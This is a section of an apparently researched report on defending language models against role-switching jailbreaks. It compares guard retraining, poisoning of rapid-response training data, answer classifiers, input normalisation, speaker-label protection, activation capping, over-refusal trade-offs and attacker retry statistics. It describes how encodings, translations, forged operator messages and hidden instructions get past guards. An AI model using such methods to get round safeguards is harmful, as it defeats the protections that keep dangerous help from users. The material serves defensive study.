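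Other defences gained less from the generated variants. Attacks succeeded about half as often as before against the pattern filter and the embedding classifier. The defensive suffix beat both the pattern filter and the fine-tuned guard without variants, but barely improved with them. A team that has only the original report and no time to generate variants might therefore choose a different defence from a team that can wait a day.

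Using a more capable model to write the imitations had a smaller effect. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest, which had 405 billion parameters, cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though some stronger models gave worse results than weaker ones. The other defences hardly benefited.

### The results closest to role-switching

None of the six attacks is a simple persona prompt like DAN. Skeleton Key comes closest, because it gets the model to say it now follows different rules. PAIR can also use fiction, and one published imitation places its request in a film script. The headline results average over all six attacks, so 93.6% isn't an estimate for role-switching alone.

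The encoding tests are relevant to a variant sweep because they measure whether a fix carries over to a format the team never used. Peng and colleagues trained the guard on requests in shifted letters and character codes, then tested it on Morse code. They also trained it on plain-text Crescendo conversations and tested it on encoded ones. But they trained the guard on all six attacks together, so its training data already included encoded requests from the cipher attack. A team that trained only on plain-text imitations of one role-switching script wouldn't have this advantage and would need to add encoded variants itself.

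The guard may also have learned a cruder rule, such as treating any unusual encoding as an attack. Ordinary WildChat queries are a poor test for this, so the team would need matched harmless prompts, such as everyday messages in Morse code or harmless requests inside a Skeleton Key script.

Some of the imitations could have encouraged such a rule. In one Skeleton Key example, the model was supposed to write a request for bomb instructions, but it wrote a question about building a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. A cipher imitation kept the encoding but turned a request about hacking into a muddled question about secure access. Both could enter the training data labelled as attacks. If many imitations fail this way, the guard learns to block the script or the encoding regardless of what the user wants.

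The experiment has other limits. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, and an automated judge decided which attacks worked. The guard saw only inputs, because Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could detect harmful answers only after sending them. The guard was also easy to mislead. It originally blocked every many-shot attack, so the researchers added a sentence to each message saying it was safe, and the guard accepted it.

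Most importantly, the researchers fixed the held-out versions in advance. Nobody studied the retrained guard to find a way past it, so the 93.6% figure doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker. Some held-out versions were also much closer to the familiar ones than others. For example, adding more examples to a many-shot prompt is a smaller change than switching to Morse code.

### Retraining the model on one rewording

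A developer can also train the main model to refuse the variants. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested this on an attack that uses no character or story, but rewords harmful requests as questions about how people did something in the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of direct requests, and to 88% of requests when the researchers tried up to 20 rewordings of each.

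They then retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense questions, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing too much. The past-tense questions covered 50 harmful requests, and the researchers tested the model on 50 others. They also measured how often it refused harmless requests about similar sensitive topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that worked | Borderline harmless requests refused |
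|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mixture contained the same number of refusals, but the number of ordinary conversations fell from about 19,300 in the 2% mixture to about 900 in the 30% mixture. The mildest retraining cut the attack's success by two-thirds and doubled false refusals. Retraining that almost completely stopped the attack raised false refusals at least sevenfold. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve this trade-off.

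The 0% results come from 50 requests, so by the rule of three the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. Those requests were new but used the same past-tense form, so the results are evidence of closure at the template level. Future-tense questions had worked on 25% of requests to the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the researchers didn't report whether the retrained versions resisted them.

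These false refusals aren't comparable to the much smaller increase in RapidResponseBench, which used everyday queries from WildChat, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones. A separate guard has a practical advantage because the team can adjust its threshold without retraining the main model.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggested why a fix might work on some variants but not others. Earlier studies had found that refusal training in English often works in other languages, perhaps because models represent translations of the same idea in similar ways. Models may represent past and present tense differently because tense affects meaning. If so, the apparent similarity of two variants is a poor guide to whether one fix will cover both, since a small change of grammar might need extra training even when a translation does not.

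### Guards that keep learning

Later studies have applied the same idea to guards that update repeatedly. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a small guard on GPT-2 that looks for inputs unlike its training data and learns from them one at a time. They tested it on ten attacks, including DAN, AIM and the nested-fiction attack DeepInception.

The guard reached its best performance on AIM after two updates but needed more for Base64, a standard computer encoding, and for Zulu. In another test, a guard learned ten attacks in turn, moving to the next once it blocked the current one 95% of the time. After all ten, it blocked every test prompt from eight of the attacks, including all three role-play scripts, but only 86% of those in Base64 and 92% of those in Zulu, and more training brought both up to 100%.

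This suggests that a familiar role-play script is easy for a guard to learn and that encoded and translated attacks take more examples. But the test prompts used the same scripts and encodings as the training prompts, with different requests inside, so a guard that learned only to block DAN's wording would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues checked for false positives on ordinary requests, but not on harmless requests inside the same scripts.

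*DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains its guard on attacks from a program that also evolves. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. *GuardrailAgent* instead collects new jailbreaks from the web and adds them to its detectors' knowledge bases. In tests with more than 1,400 harmful queries and ten attack methods, it detected 93.9%. Both results are averages over many kinds of attack, so they are weak evidence of how completely a guard covers the variants of one incident.

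Researchers have usually decided for themselves what counts as a new variant. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) allows a more realistic test because its 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries are in date order, from February to December 2023. A team can train on one period and test on the next, so the held-out attacks are ones that people came up with later.

### Evidence from a live product

The most detailed account of a working system comes from Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Several of them worked for Sangfor, a Chinese security company that has used the system since April 2026 to update its guard. The process has five steps:

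1. Staff confirm a new attack and collect at least 30 examples.
2. Language models work out the attack's rewriting rules and apply them to plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless.
3. An automated check looks for mislabelled examples and sends them back for repair.
4. The system retrains the guard on the new examples and those from earlier rounds.
5. It releases the new version only if the guard scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new attack and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

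A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a low-resource language, and staff took over. The models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language, so the examples were poor. Translated variants may therefore be hardest to generate in the languages where the guard most needs them.

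In the round that dealt with role-play, the original guard caught 97.4% of the harmful role-plays in the test set but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of the harmful ones and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones, so the improvement was almost entirely in false positives. In one harmless example, a Roman fire officer directs an evacuation, while in a harmful one the model plays an illegal drug that advertises itself to new users. Because the training data contained both kinds, the guard had to learn that giving the model a character doesn't by itself make a prompt harmful.

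The past-tense study balanced its refusal examples with ordinary conversations rather than harmless questions in the past tense. That may be one reason false refusals rose in that study and fell in Sangfor's, although the two studies retrained very different models.

The 66.9% figure overstates how often the guard blocked ordinary role-play, because the test set deliberately included harmless traffic that the guard had wrongly blocked. Ming and colleagues also say the harmful prompts were attacks that the guard let through, which is hard to reconcile with the original guard catching nearly all of them.

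Their tests on published attacks are better evidence of whether the guard generalises. The researchers tested it on versions of three published attacks that the system had never used for training. They reported F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false positives. Because these test sets contained only attacks, the score gives the share that the guard caught:

share caught = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

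| Published attack | Caught before the relevant round | Caught after it |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 80% | 96% |
| Classical Chinese | 60% | 89% |
| Symbolic logic | 63% | 86% |

The share of nested-fiction attacks that got past Sangfor's guard fell by about four-fifths, and the shares for the other two attacks fell by 72% and 62%. These reductions are large, but smaller than the 93.6% in RapidResponseBench. The measures differ, since the main model may still refuse an attack that gets past Sangfor's guard. Sangfor's system also handles only single messages and replies, so these results don't cover attacks that build up a character over a long conversation.

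Larger companies have adopted similar methods. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said it expected people to find new jailbreaks and would have to improve its defences quickly. Its report on those protections lists rapid response as one of six parts of the plan. OpenAI uses a rapid-response loop against prompt injection, and released a retrained model for its Atlas browser after its own automated testing found a new class of attack. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

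These examples show that companies consider the method useful, but not how many attacks it has stopped. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response works best when an attacker would need to use a jailbroken model for a long time to cause serious harm, because the company can fix the weakness before much damage occurs. It offers less protection when a single answer could cause a disaster.

### When attackers contaminate the reports

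Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how a company generated its training data might exploit the process. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that this was possible. The process labels anything a model writes in imitation of a reported jailbreak as an attack. Huang and colleagues hid instructions in the reported jailbreaks that led the model to write harmless text instead, so the guard's training data included harmless text labelled as an attack.

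In the experiment, 18 contaminated reports out of 900 were enough to affect the guard. Each report produced an average of 3.33 imitations, so the 18 supplied about 60 of the guard's 6,000 training examples, or 1%. These examples could have either of two effects, depending on the attacker's aim.

The first was to make the guard block legitimate requests on a chosen subject or in a chosen format. The contaminated guard blocked every multiple-choice question in one test and 98% of questions about professional law in another. A guard trained on clean reports blocked almost none. The effect was weaker for some subjects, such as high-school biology, where the guard blocked 47%. The contaminated guard blocked an average of 77.8% of questions across five targeted subjects, compared with 4.7% for other subjects.

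The second effect was a blind spot. The guard learned to treat an unrelated, harmless theme as a sign of safety, so an attacker could get harmful requests past it by adding that theme. A 1% share of the training data was enough to cause this. In the strongest results, the guard missed 98% of plain harmful requests with the theme added. The blind spot was less reliable for requests also disguised as jailbreaks, and one version had no effect on encoded attacks.

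Confirming that a report contains a real jailbreak doesn't prevent this, because the contaminated reports still worked as attacks. An automated check classed 97% of them as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones. The usual test for false positives may not help either. When Huang and colleagues targeted questions that mentioned a particular AI product, the guard still blocked fewer than 1% of ordinary WildChat queries, so a team that watched only its average refusal rate would have missed the problem.

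One remedy is to screen reports for hidden instructions before generating imitations. Huang and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which missed 10.3% of the contaminated reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For the hardest kind of contamination, it missed 24.1%. Trying to clean the flagged reports also worked badly, deleting the whole report in 35% of cases and leaving traces of the hidden instructions in 56%.

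Generating the imitations with a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection was more promising. It cut false positives on the law questions from 98% to zero. However, the researchers hadn't adapted their hidden instructions to that model, and other studies have found ways around its defences.

The team can also check every imitation before training on it. If the text no longer asks for forbidden help, it shouldn't be labelled an attack. This check would catch deliberate contamination as well as accidental failures like the neighbourhood warning device. Huang and colleagues caution that a strict filter could remove some of the variety that makes the imitations useful, so people should read a sample of what it rejects.

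Before release, the team should compare the old and new guards on harmless prompts in many subjects and formats, and report the results for each group separately. A sudden rise in blocked law questions would stand out. The blind spot is harder to find this way, because only the attacker knows which theme triggers it and a team can't try every theme. The blind spot also appeared when Huang and colleagues put contaminated examples into the training data without using an imitating model.

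That makes it important to know where each training example came from. A team could limit how many examples descend from one reporter or account, and keep the previous guard ready in case it has to withdraw the new one. Sangfor's system retrains from the original base model in every round, so staff can discard an entire bad round. Staff also confirm each new attack themselves before the system generates examples. Ming and colleagues kept this step because it makes the training data harder to poison.

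## Which fixes do not depend on the attack's wording, and what do they block by mistake?

A guard trained on imitations of an attack may miss a variant unlike any of them. Other fixes rely on something that rewording doesn't change. A guard can check the answer for forbidden help, or convert a disguised prompt to plain text before judging it. The company can stop users from passing off their own text as a trusted speaker's, or keep the model's internal activity close to what it is when the model acts as its normal assistant character. Each fix misses some variants of a role-switching attack, and each blocks different legitimate users by mistake.

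### Judging the answer

However an attacker words a request, the forbidden help still has to appear in the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built classifiers for Anthropic from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The one for chemical weapons, for example, allowed explanations of household chemicals but not advice on purifying restricted ones. A language model wrote examples of allowed and forbidden prompts and answers, and the researchers made more versions using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one classifier on the prompts to check what users send, and another on the answers to check what the model writes.

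The answer classifier updates its score with every token and cuts the answer off when the score passes a threshold. In a test on 10,000 attacks, harmful content got out before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases. A slower guard might let the user read a dangerous answer before removing it, as DeepSeek's service did.

Anthropic's summary post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The paper supports this figure. The researchers discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training, so broken attacks didn't make the classifiers look more effective. They also built a subset of 5,681 attempts using transformations that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations,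 and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The main human test used a prototype rather than the version with the low refusal rate. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and none found a single technique that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

Anthropic then put a guarded version of Claude online for a week. For the first five days, no participant got answers to all eight questions. Four then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic lists encodings, role-play and harmless substitutes for key words among the most successful strategies. The guards made these variants harder to use but did not fully block them.

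Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit the separation between the two guards. For instance, they could get the model to refer to dangerous reagents as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a guard that hadn't seen the prompt. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This halved the rate of serious attacks but increased the guards' computation by 50%.

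To bring the cost down, they put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. In the final version this is a probe, which uses internal activity that the main model produces anyway. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe also avoids part of the decoding problem that a small guard faces, because it uses the main model's own activity. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a probe did almost as well as a fine-tuned classifier. The two tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together.

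In the next table, an attack is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Guard system | Serious attacks per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer guards | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
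| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.0088 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The new design's refusal rate is just under a third lower than the older design's in a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design themselves and measured a rate of 0.073%, against 0.05% for the new one. Anthropic's larger headline drop of 87% comes from comparing the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025.

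The final attack rate is also based on a single success. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none by chance. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

These guards depend less on wording, but their constitutions cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A persona that writes phishing emails would get past them unless the company added rules for phishing.

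### Decoding and translating before the guard reads

A small guard may miss an encoded or translated request that the main model understands. One remedy is input normalisation, which converts each message to a standard form, usually plain text in the language the guard handles best. The system decodes any known encodings, repeats this in case the attacker used several layers, and translates the result. The guard then checks both the original and the converted text. The main model can still receive the original, so a legitimate user gets an answer in their own language.

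Sharma and colleagues used this method for scoring. A language model turned any disguised text, such as Base64, into plain English before their automated judge assessed an answer. But they scored the answers afterward, when no user was waiting for a reply.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related defence that restructures prompts instead of decoding them. A language model breaks the request into a structured list of its parts, then rebuilds the request using only that list. If important content has disappeared or changed, the system blocks the original. The idea is that a plain request survives this process, while one hidden in symbols or scattered through code tends to lose something. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original prompt. The paper tests the two checks separately and together on Qwen2.5-72B.

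| Attack success rate | No defence | Rebuild and compare | Direct check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests hidden in code-like text | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| DAN persona prompts | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |

Rebuilding the prompt almost eliminated the code attacks but did almost nothing against DAN, which is already in plain language. The first row is also weak evidence about whether the defence stops ciphers, because the cipher version of the code attacks never worked on the undefended model.

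Normalisation depends on accurate conversion. Poor machine translation can lose the harmful part of a Kiswahili prompt or make an innocent one look suspicious, and even a competent translation can change a judge's verdict, as the earlier tests of translated answers showed. A decoder for standard formats can't recover a private code that the attacker has taught the model during the conversation. An exchange classifier has a better chance of catching this attack because its input includes the messages that teach the code as well as the coded answer.

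### Protecting speaker labels

Chat software usually gives the model a conversation as one long text, with reserved markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. If a user can type those markers and have the system treat them as real, they can forge a message from the operator or an earlier reply from the assistant. To prevent this, the company's server should add the markers itself and convert any user-typed markers into ordinary characters. This works regardless of the language or story surrounding the forgery.

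It doesn't stop text that merely sounds official, since models judge speakers largely by style, as Ye and colleagues found. The company therefore also has to train the model to rank instructions by their source, following an order like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The training examples should include messages whose style conflicts with their source label, such as an official-sounding notice inside a user's message or a casually worded instruction in a real system message. Otherwise, the model could learn the style and ignore the label.

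Another option is to rewrite untrusted text in a neutral style before the model reads it. Restyling made Ye and colleagues' own attacks far less successful, but they did it to test why one kind of attack works. A finished defence would also have to preserve the style of text that users want the model to edit or imitate.

Label protection has no effect on a prompt like DAN, in which the user openly asks for a character and forges nothing. It can even help an attacker who controls a real system message, as any developer building on a model does. In Anthropic's public test, successful role-plays often came through the system prompt. A model that ranks instructions correctly would give a persona set there more weight than one from a user, and only rules above the developer's level could block it.

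### Holding the model near its usual character

The most direct fix for persona drift is to change the model's internal activity. To find the direction that tracks it, *The Assistant Axis* recorded three open models playing 275 roles. The researchers averaged the activity for each role, then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the normal assistant. They used the result, *v*, to set a floor on how far the model could drift, a method they call activation capping. At each token, it changes the activity *h* as follows:

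*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h*·*v* measures how assistant-like the activity is, and *τ* is the floor. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the floor is 5. If the activity measures 3, the formula adds 2*v*, which raises the measurement to 5. If it measures 6, the formula leaves the activity unchanged.

The researchers tried 1,100 persona jailbreaks covering 44 kinds of harm. Between 65.3% and 88.5% worked, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they asked the questions without a persona. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on the two models where they tested it, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

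At those starting rates, a 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35% of attacks working. The real reduction may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same kind of prompts. They tested open models without reasoning switched on, so the result may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

A capped model can still role-play. When one prompt cast Qwen 3 32B as a broker of inside information, the capped model took the part but suggested legal alternatives or refused the harmful requests. However, distance from the assistant character is only a rough sign of danger. An angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Practical how-to questions also moved the model back towards its assistant character, so the cap might do little against a harmful request that looks like a routine technical question.

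Work on other internal defences suggests that the choice of signal matters when an attack changes form. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these defences, including its own, on Llama 3.1 8B. CAST relies on a direction fixed in advance, and AdaSteer adjusts its steering to each prompt. TERM, which uses no fixed direction, measures how widely the model spreads its attention compared with when it read the prompt. If the spread stays unusually wide, TERM weakens or reverses one layer's contribution.

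| Defence | AIM persona attacks stopped | Cipher attacks stopped | Multilingual attacks stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 0% | 22% | 5.6% |
| CAST | 100% | 0% | 46% | 5.0% |
| AdaSteer | 100% | 82% | 100% | 2.1% |
| TERM | 89% | 99% | 97% | 1.4% |

None of these methods is activation capping, and the model is small, but CAST's results show the risk of testing only on persona prompts. CAST scored perfectly on those prompts but stopped no ciphers.

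### One persona prompt in four versions

Suppose a company uses all four fixes and receives a report of the invented lecturer prompt, in which a teacher at a hacking school writes working attack code. The company's constitution forbids such code. After the team blocks the English wording, the attacker sends the prompt in Kiswahili, then in Base64 with an instruction to answer in Base64. Finally, the attacker adds a forged operator message approving the lesson. The table shows the expected result for each fix, based on how it works.

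| Version | Exchange guard | Normalisation | Speaker labels | Activation capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English persona | Should catch the code in the answer | Nothing to convert | Nothing forged | Stops some attempts |
| Kiswahili | Should still catch the code | Helps if the translation is good | Nothing forged | May help, but needs testing in Kiswahili |
| Base64 question and answer | May miss it unless it can decode Base64 or blocks unreadable text | Should catch it, if it also decodes the answer | Nothing forged | Uncertain |
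| Forged operator message | Should catch the code | Nothing to convert | Removes the false authority, but not the persona | Stops some attempts |

The exchange guard does well against the Kiswahili version partly because the attack produces code, which looks much the same whatever language the lecturer speaks. Instructions for a fraud would be written in Kiswahili, so the guard would have to work in Kiswahili to catch them.

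The team should test each layer with the others switched off. Otherwise the exchange guard could catch nearly everything, and the team might not notice that the label protection had stopped working. The team also shouldn't assume that the layers fail independently. Suppose the exchange guard misses 10% of the Kiswahili variants and capping misses 30%. If the failures are independent, 3% of the variants get past both layers, but if capping fails on every variant that the guard misses, 10% do.

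### Who gets blocked by mistake

Some defences look strong because they refuse almost every request, including harmless ones. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, SmoothLLM, which alters several copies of each prompt and combines the results, let only 0.4% of attacks succeed on average but refused 96.4% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 2 allowed 2.6% of attacks and refused 59.1% of harmless requests. DoubtProbe allowed 3.3% of attacks and refused 1.9% of harmless requests, although its refusal rate rose to 4.6% on a different model.

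A low average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. The 2025 version of Anthropic's guard classifiers barely affected ordinary traffic, but it blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless chemistry questions from chatbot users. On exam questions, Sharma and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 1.5% for an easier chemistry set and 26% for a graduate-level one, so people with the most advanced legitimate questions were the most affected. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so part of the problem was the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

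Programmers and speakers of less-served languages face a different risk of being blocked by mistake. The 2025 prompt classifier's instructions were to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the content, and any conversation it couldn't understand. These rules make sense against private codes, but the first also applies to a student testing a homework cipher or a linguist teaching the model the grammar of a language with few written texts. A classifier that handles a language poorly could also flag an ordinary conversation in that language as unintelligible.

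Sharma and colleagues gave no refusal rates for either group. A team that adopts such rules should measure refusal rates on harmless encoded files, code that decodes data, and everyday conversations in each language it serves. It could also decode what it can, judge the content, and automatically block only cases where the attacker sets up a private code and asks for the answer in it.

A guard that checks the content of an answer should cause writers less trouble than one that reacts to role-play. It should let a villain threaten the hero, though it may stop him from explaining a real poison in usable detail. Activation capping is riskier for fiction. Requests for a particular author's voice were among those that moved models away from the assistant character, and none of the four capability tests measured fiction. If capping made a villain talk like a helpful assistant, the novelist would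 lose the character even though the model hadn't refused. Teams therefore need to rate the quality of role-play as well as count refusals.

### Narrowing the block on biology

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block in August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the less capable model.

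Fable 5 now gives users more help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and it gives health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Describing harmless uses can also improve security. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples of permitted subjects made their guards over 40% better at detecting attacks. A guard that recognises harmless chemistry can be stricter about everything else without refusing too many ordinary requests.

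The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Anthropic didn't publish the share of legitimate biology requests that the new classifier still blocks, or the attack success rate before and after the change. It says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. A company that moves a boundary like this should also rerun its old role-switching variants, since attackers using a patient or teacher persona can now start from a wider range of permitted requests.

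### How wide should the safety margin be?

Anthropic argues that a block should start wide because a wrongly blocked user loses some time or gets a weaker answer, whereas help with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe. It may be impossible to tell from the request alone whether its purpose is harmful. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

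Even imperfect blocking may help when an attacker has to complete many steps. Sharma and colleagues give an example with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with full help from the model and a 50% chance with half the detail. If the guards leave full help on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.77. The chance of finishing all 50 falls from 0.95⁵⁰, about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, about two in a million. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the effect would be smaller.

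Suppose that widening a block's margin stops 10,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the harmful answer might help start an epidemic, but not if it repeats what a textbook says. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model inconveniences legitimate users less, but it doesn't protect anyone if the weaker model can give the same dangerous answer, which was the problem with Fable 5's cyber classifier.

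Mistaken blocks also affect some users more than others. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals more permissive safeguards for biology work, and the company plans further access for researchers. A university laboratory can probably prove what it does, but a student, an independent researcher or a small clinic may find that much harder. Verification can therefore leave the people with the fewest alternatives subject to the broadest blocks.

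Against role-switching attacks, a wide margin around a dangerous subject such as pathogen design limits what an attacker can get through any persona, language or encoding, though it also blocks some legitimate scientists. A wide margin around personas, unfamiliar languages or encoded text affects far more people with no connection to the danger, and an attacker can avoid it by switching to another form. A company can justify a wide margin around a subject while it works on a more precise classifier, provided that it publishes who is still losing access, but a wide margin around a form is much harder to defend.

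## Does the fix hold against attackers who adapt and through later model releases?

A fix that stops 99% of attempts still lets one in a hundred through, and an attacker can try again after every refusal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a 1% success rate, the attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts and a 63% chance after 100.

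| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for an even chance | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 99% |
| 1% | 69 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 1% |

Cutting the success rate tenfold means an attacker needs about ten times as many prompts to succeed. That may be enough against someone who types prompts by hand, but a program sending one prompt a second would send 6,932 in under two hours if nothing stopped it.

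### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds, but some requests succeed much more often than others. Suppose a team measures an average success rate of 1%, but one request in ten works 10% of the time and the other nine never work. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request then has about a 10% chance of getting it within 100 attempts, not the 63% the formula gives. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the chance stays at 1% no matter how many times the attacker retries.

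*Depth, Not Breadth* shows how large the difference can be. The researchers sent each of 100 harmful requests 100 times to small open models, disguised as a code-completion exercise. LlamaGuard-3, an openly available guard, stopped 95.6% of the attempts on Gemma 2 9B. The roughly 440 attempts that succeeded all came from ten requests, an average of 44 each. If the successes had fallen at random, about 99 of the 100 requests would have worked at least once.

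The researchers also tested SAGE, a defence that tells the model to assess each request before answering it. SAGE stopped 99.8% of the attempts on Gemma, but 12 requests still worked at least once. SAGE and LlamaGuard-3 did about equally well against someone with 100 tries, but a team that compared only the rates per attempt would have thought SAGE far better.

The difference comes from whether the verdict can change between runs. LlamaGuard-3 always gives the same verdict for the same text, so sending 100 copies of a prompt tests it only once. SAGE has the model judge the request and answer it in a single response, which varies from run to run, so each retry gives the attacker a new verdict as well as a new answer.

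To check this, the researchers turned off random variation in the models' responses. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which gets a verdict from a separate model with fixed settings.

| Requests that worked at least once, out of 100 | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, variation on | 97 | 12 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 9B, variation off | 74 | 0 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, variation on | 98 | 17 | 20 |
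| Qwen2.5 7B, variation off | 86 | 1 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, variation on | 96 | 59 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, variation off | 83 | 16 | 13 |

Most of SAGE's failures disappeared, while SelfDefend's results changed much less. On a larger 70B Llama model, the gap between the two defences was too small to rule out chance. The researchers recommend a separate check with a fixed verdict, though they did not measure how much delay, cost or mistaken blocking it would add.

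A team can estimate the effect of retries without assuming independence. If it runs a request *M* times and *k* runs succeed, the chance that *N* of those runs, picked at random, include a success is:

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) ÷ C(*M*, *N*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If a request succeeded in five of 100 runs, someone with ten tries would have a 42% chance of succeeding at least once. The team then averages this figure over all its requests.

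This works only if the runs are different attempts. In an early version of their experiment, the researchers ran the same prompt 100 times on a model with its random variation switched off, so the runs were nearly identical. They now recommend counting the distinct answers. A low count may also mean that a guard keeps returning the same refusal message, so someone has to check the cause.

### What rate limits and bans change

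If a company suspends an account after ten blocked attempts and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding with one account and about a 50% chance with seven. A limit of ten attempts a day would instead spread the 69 attempts needed for a 50% chance over a week. Both measures make the attack slower and more expensive and give the company time to notice it and retrain its guard, but neither repairs the weakness.

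Bans have to allow for the guard's mistakes. Anthropic's most recent published classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a business whose software sends 20,000 harmless messages would have about ten blocked by mistake, and would lose its account under a rule that bans customers after ten blocks. A better rule would consider the share of a customer's messages that are blocked, or require someone to read the flagged messages before suspending the customer. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that experts consider monitoring flawed because companies have to track a huge volume of activity and are wary of barring legitimate users.

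A company can also limit only the attempts it sees. The CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked directly on leading commercial systems. An attacker can make thousands of attempts on a home computer, then send only the most promising prompts to the target. Those prompts could succeed far more often than the broad sample of variants the company tested.

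Attackers also share what they find. Once someone posts a working role-switching script, the next user doesn't need 69 attempts, and a limit on each account does little to stop a thousand people from each using the script once. The company then has to find the script quickly, in its own records or on public forums, and block it.

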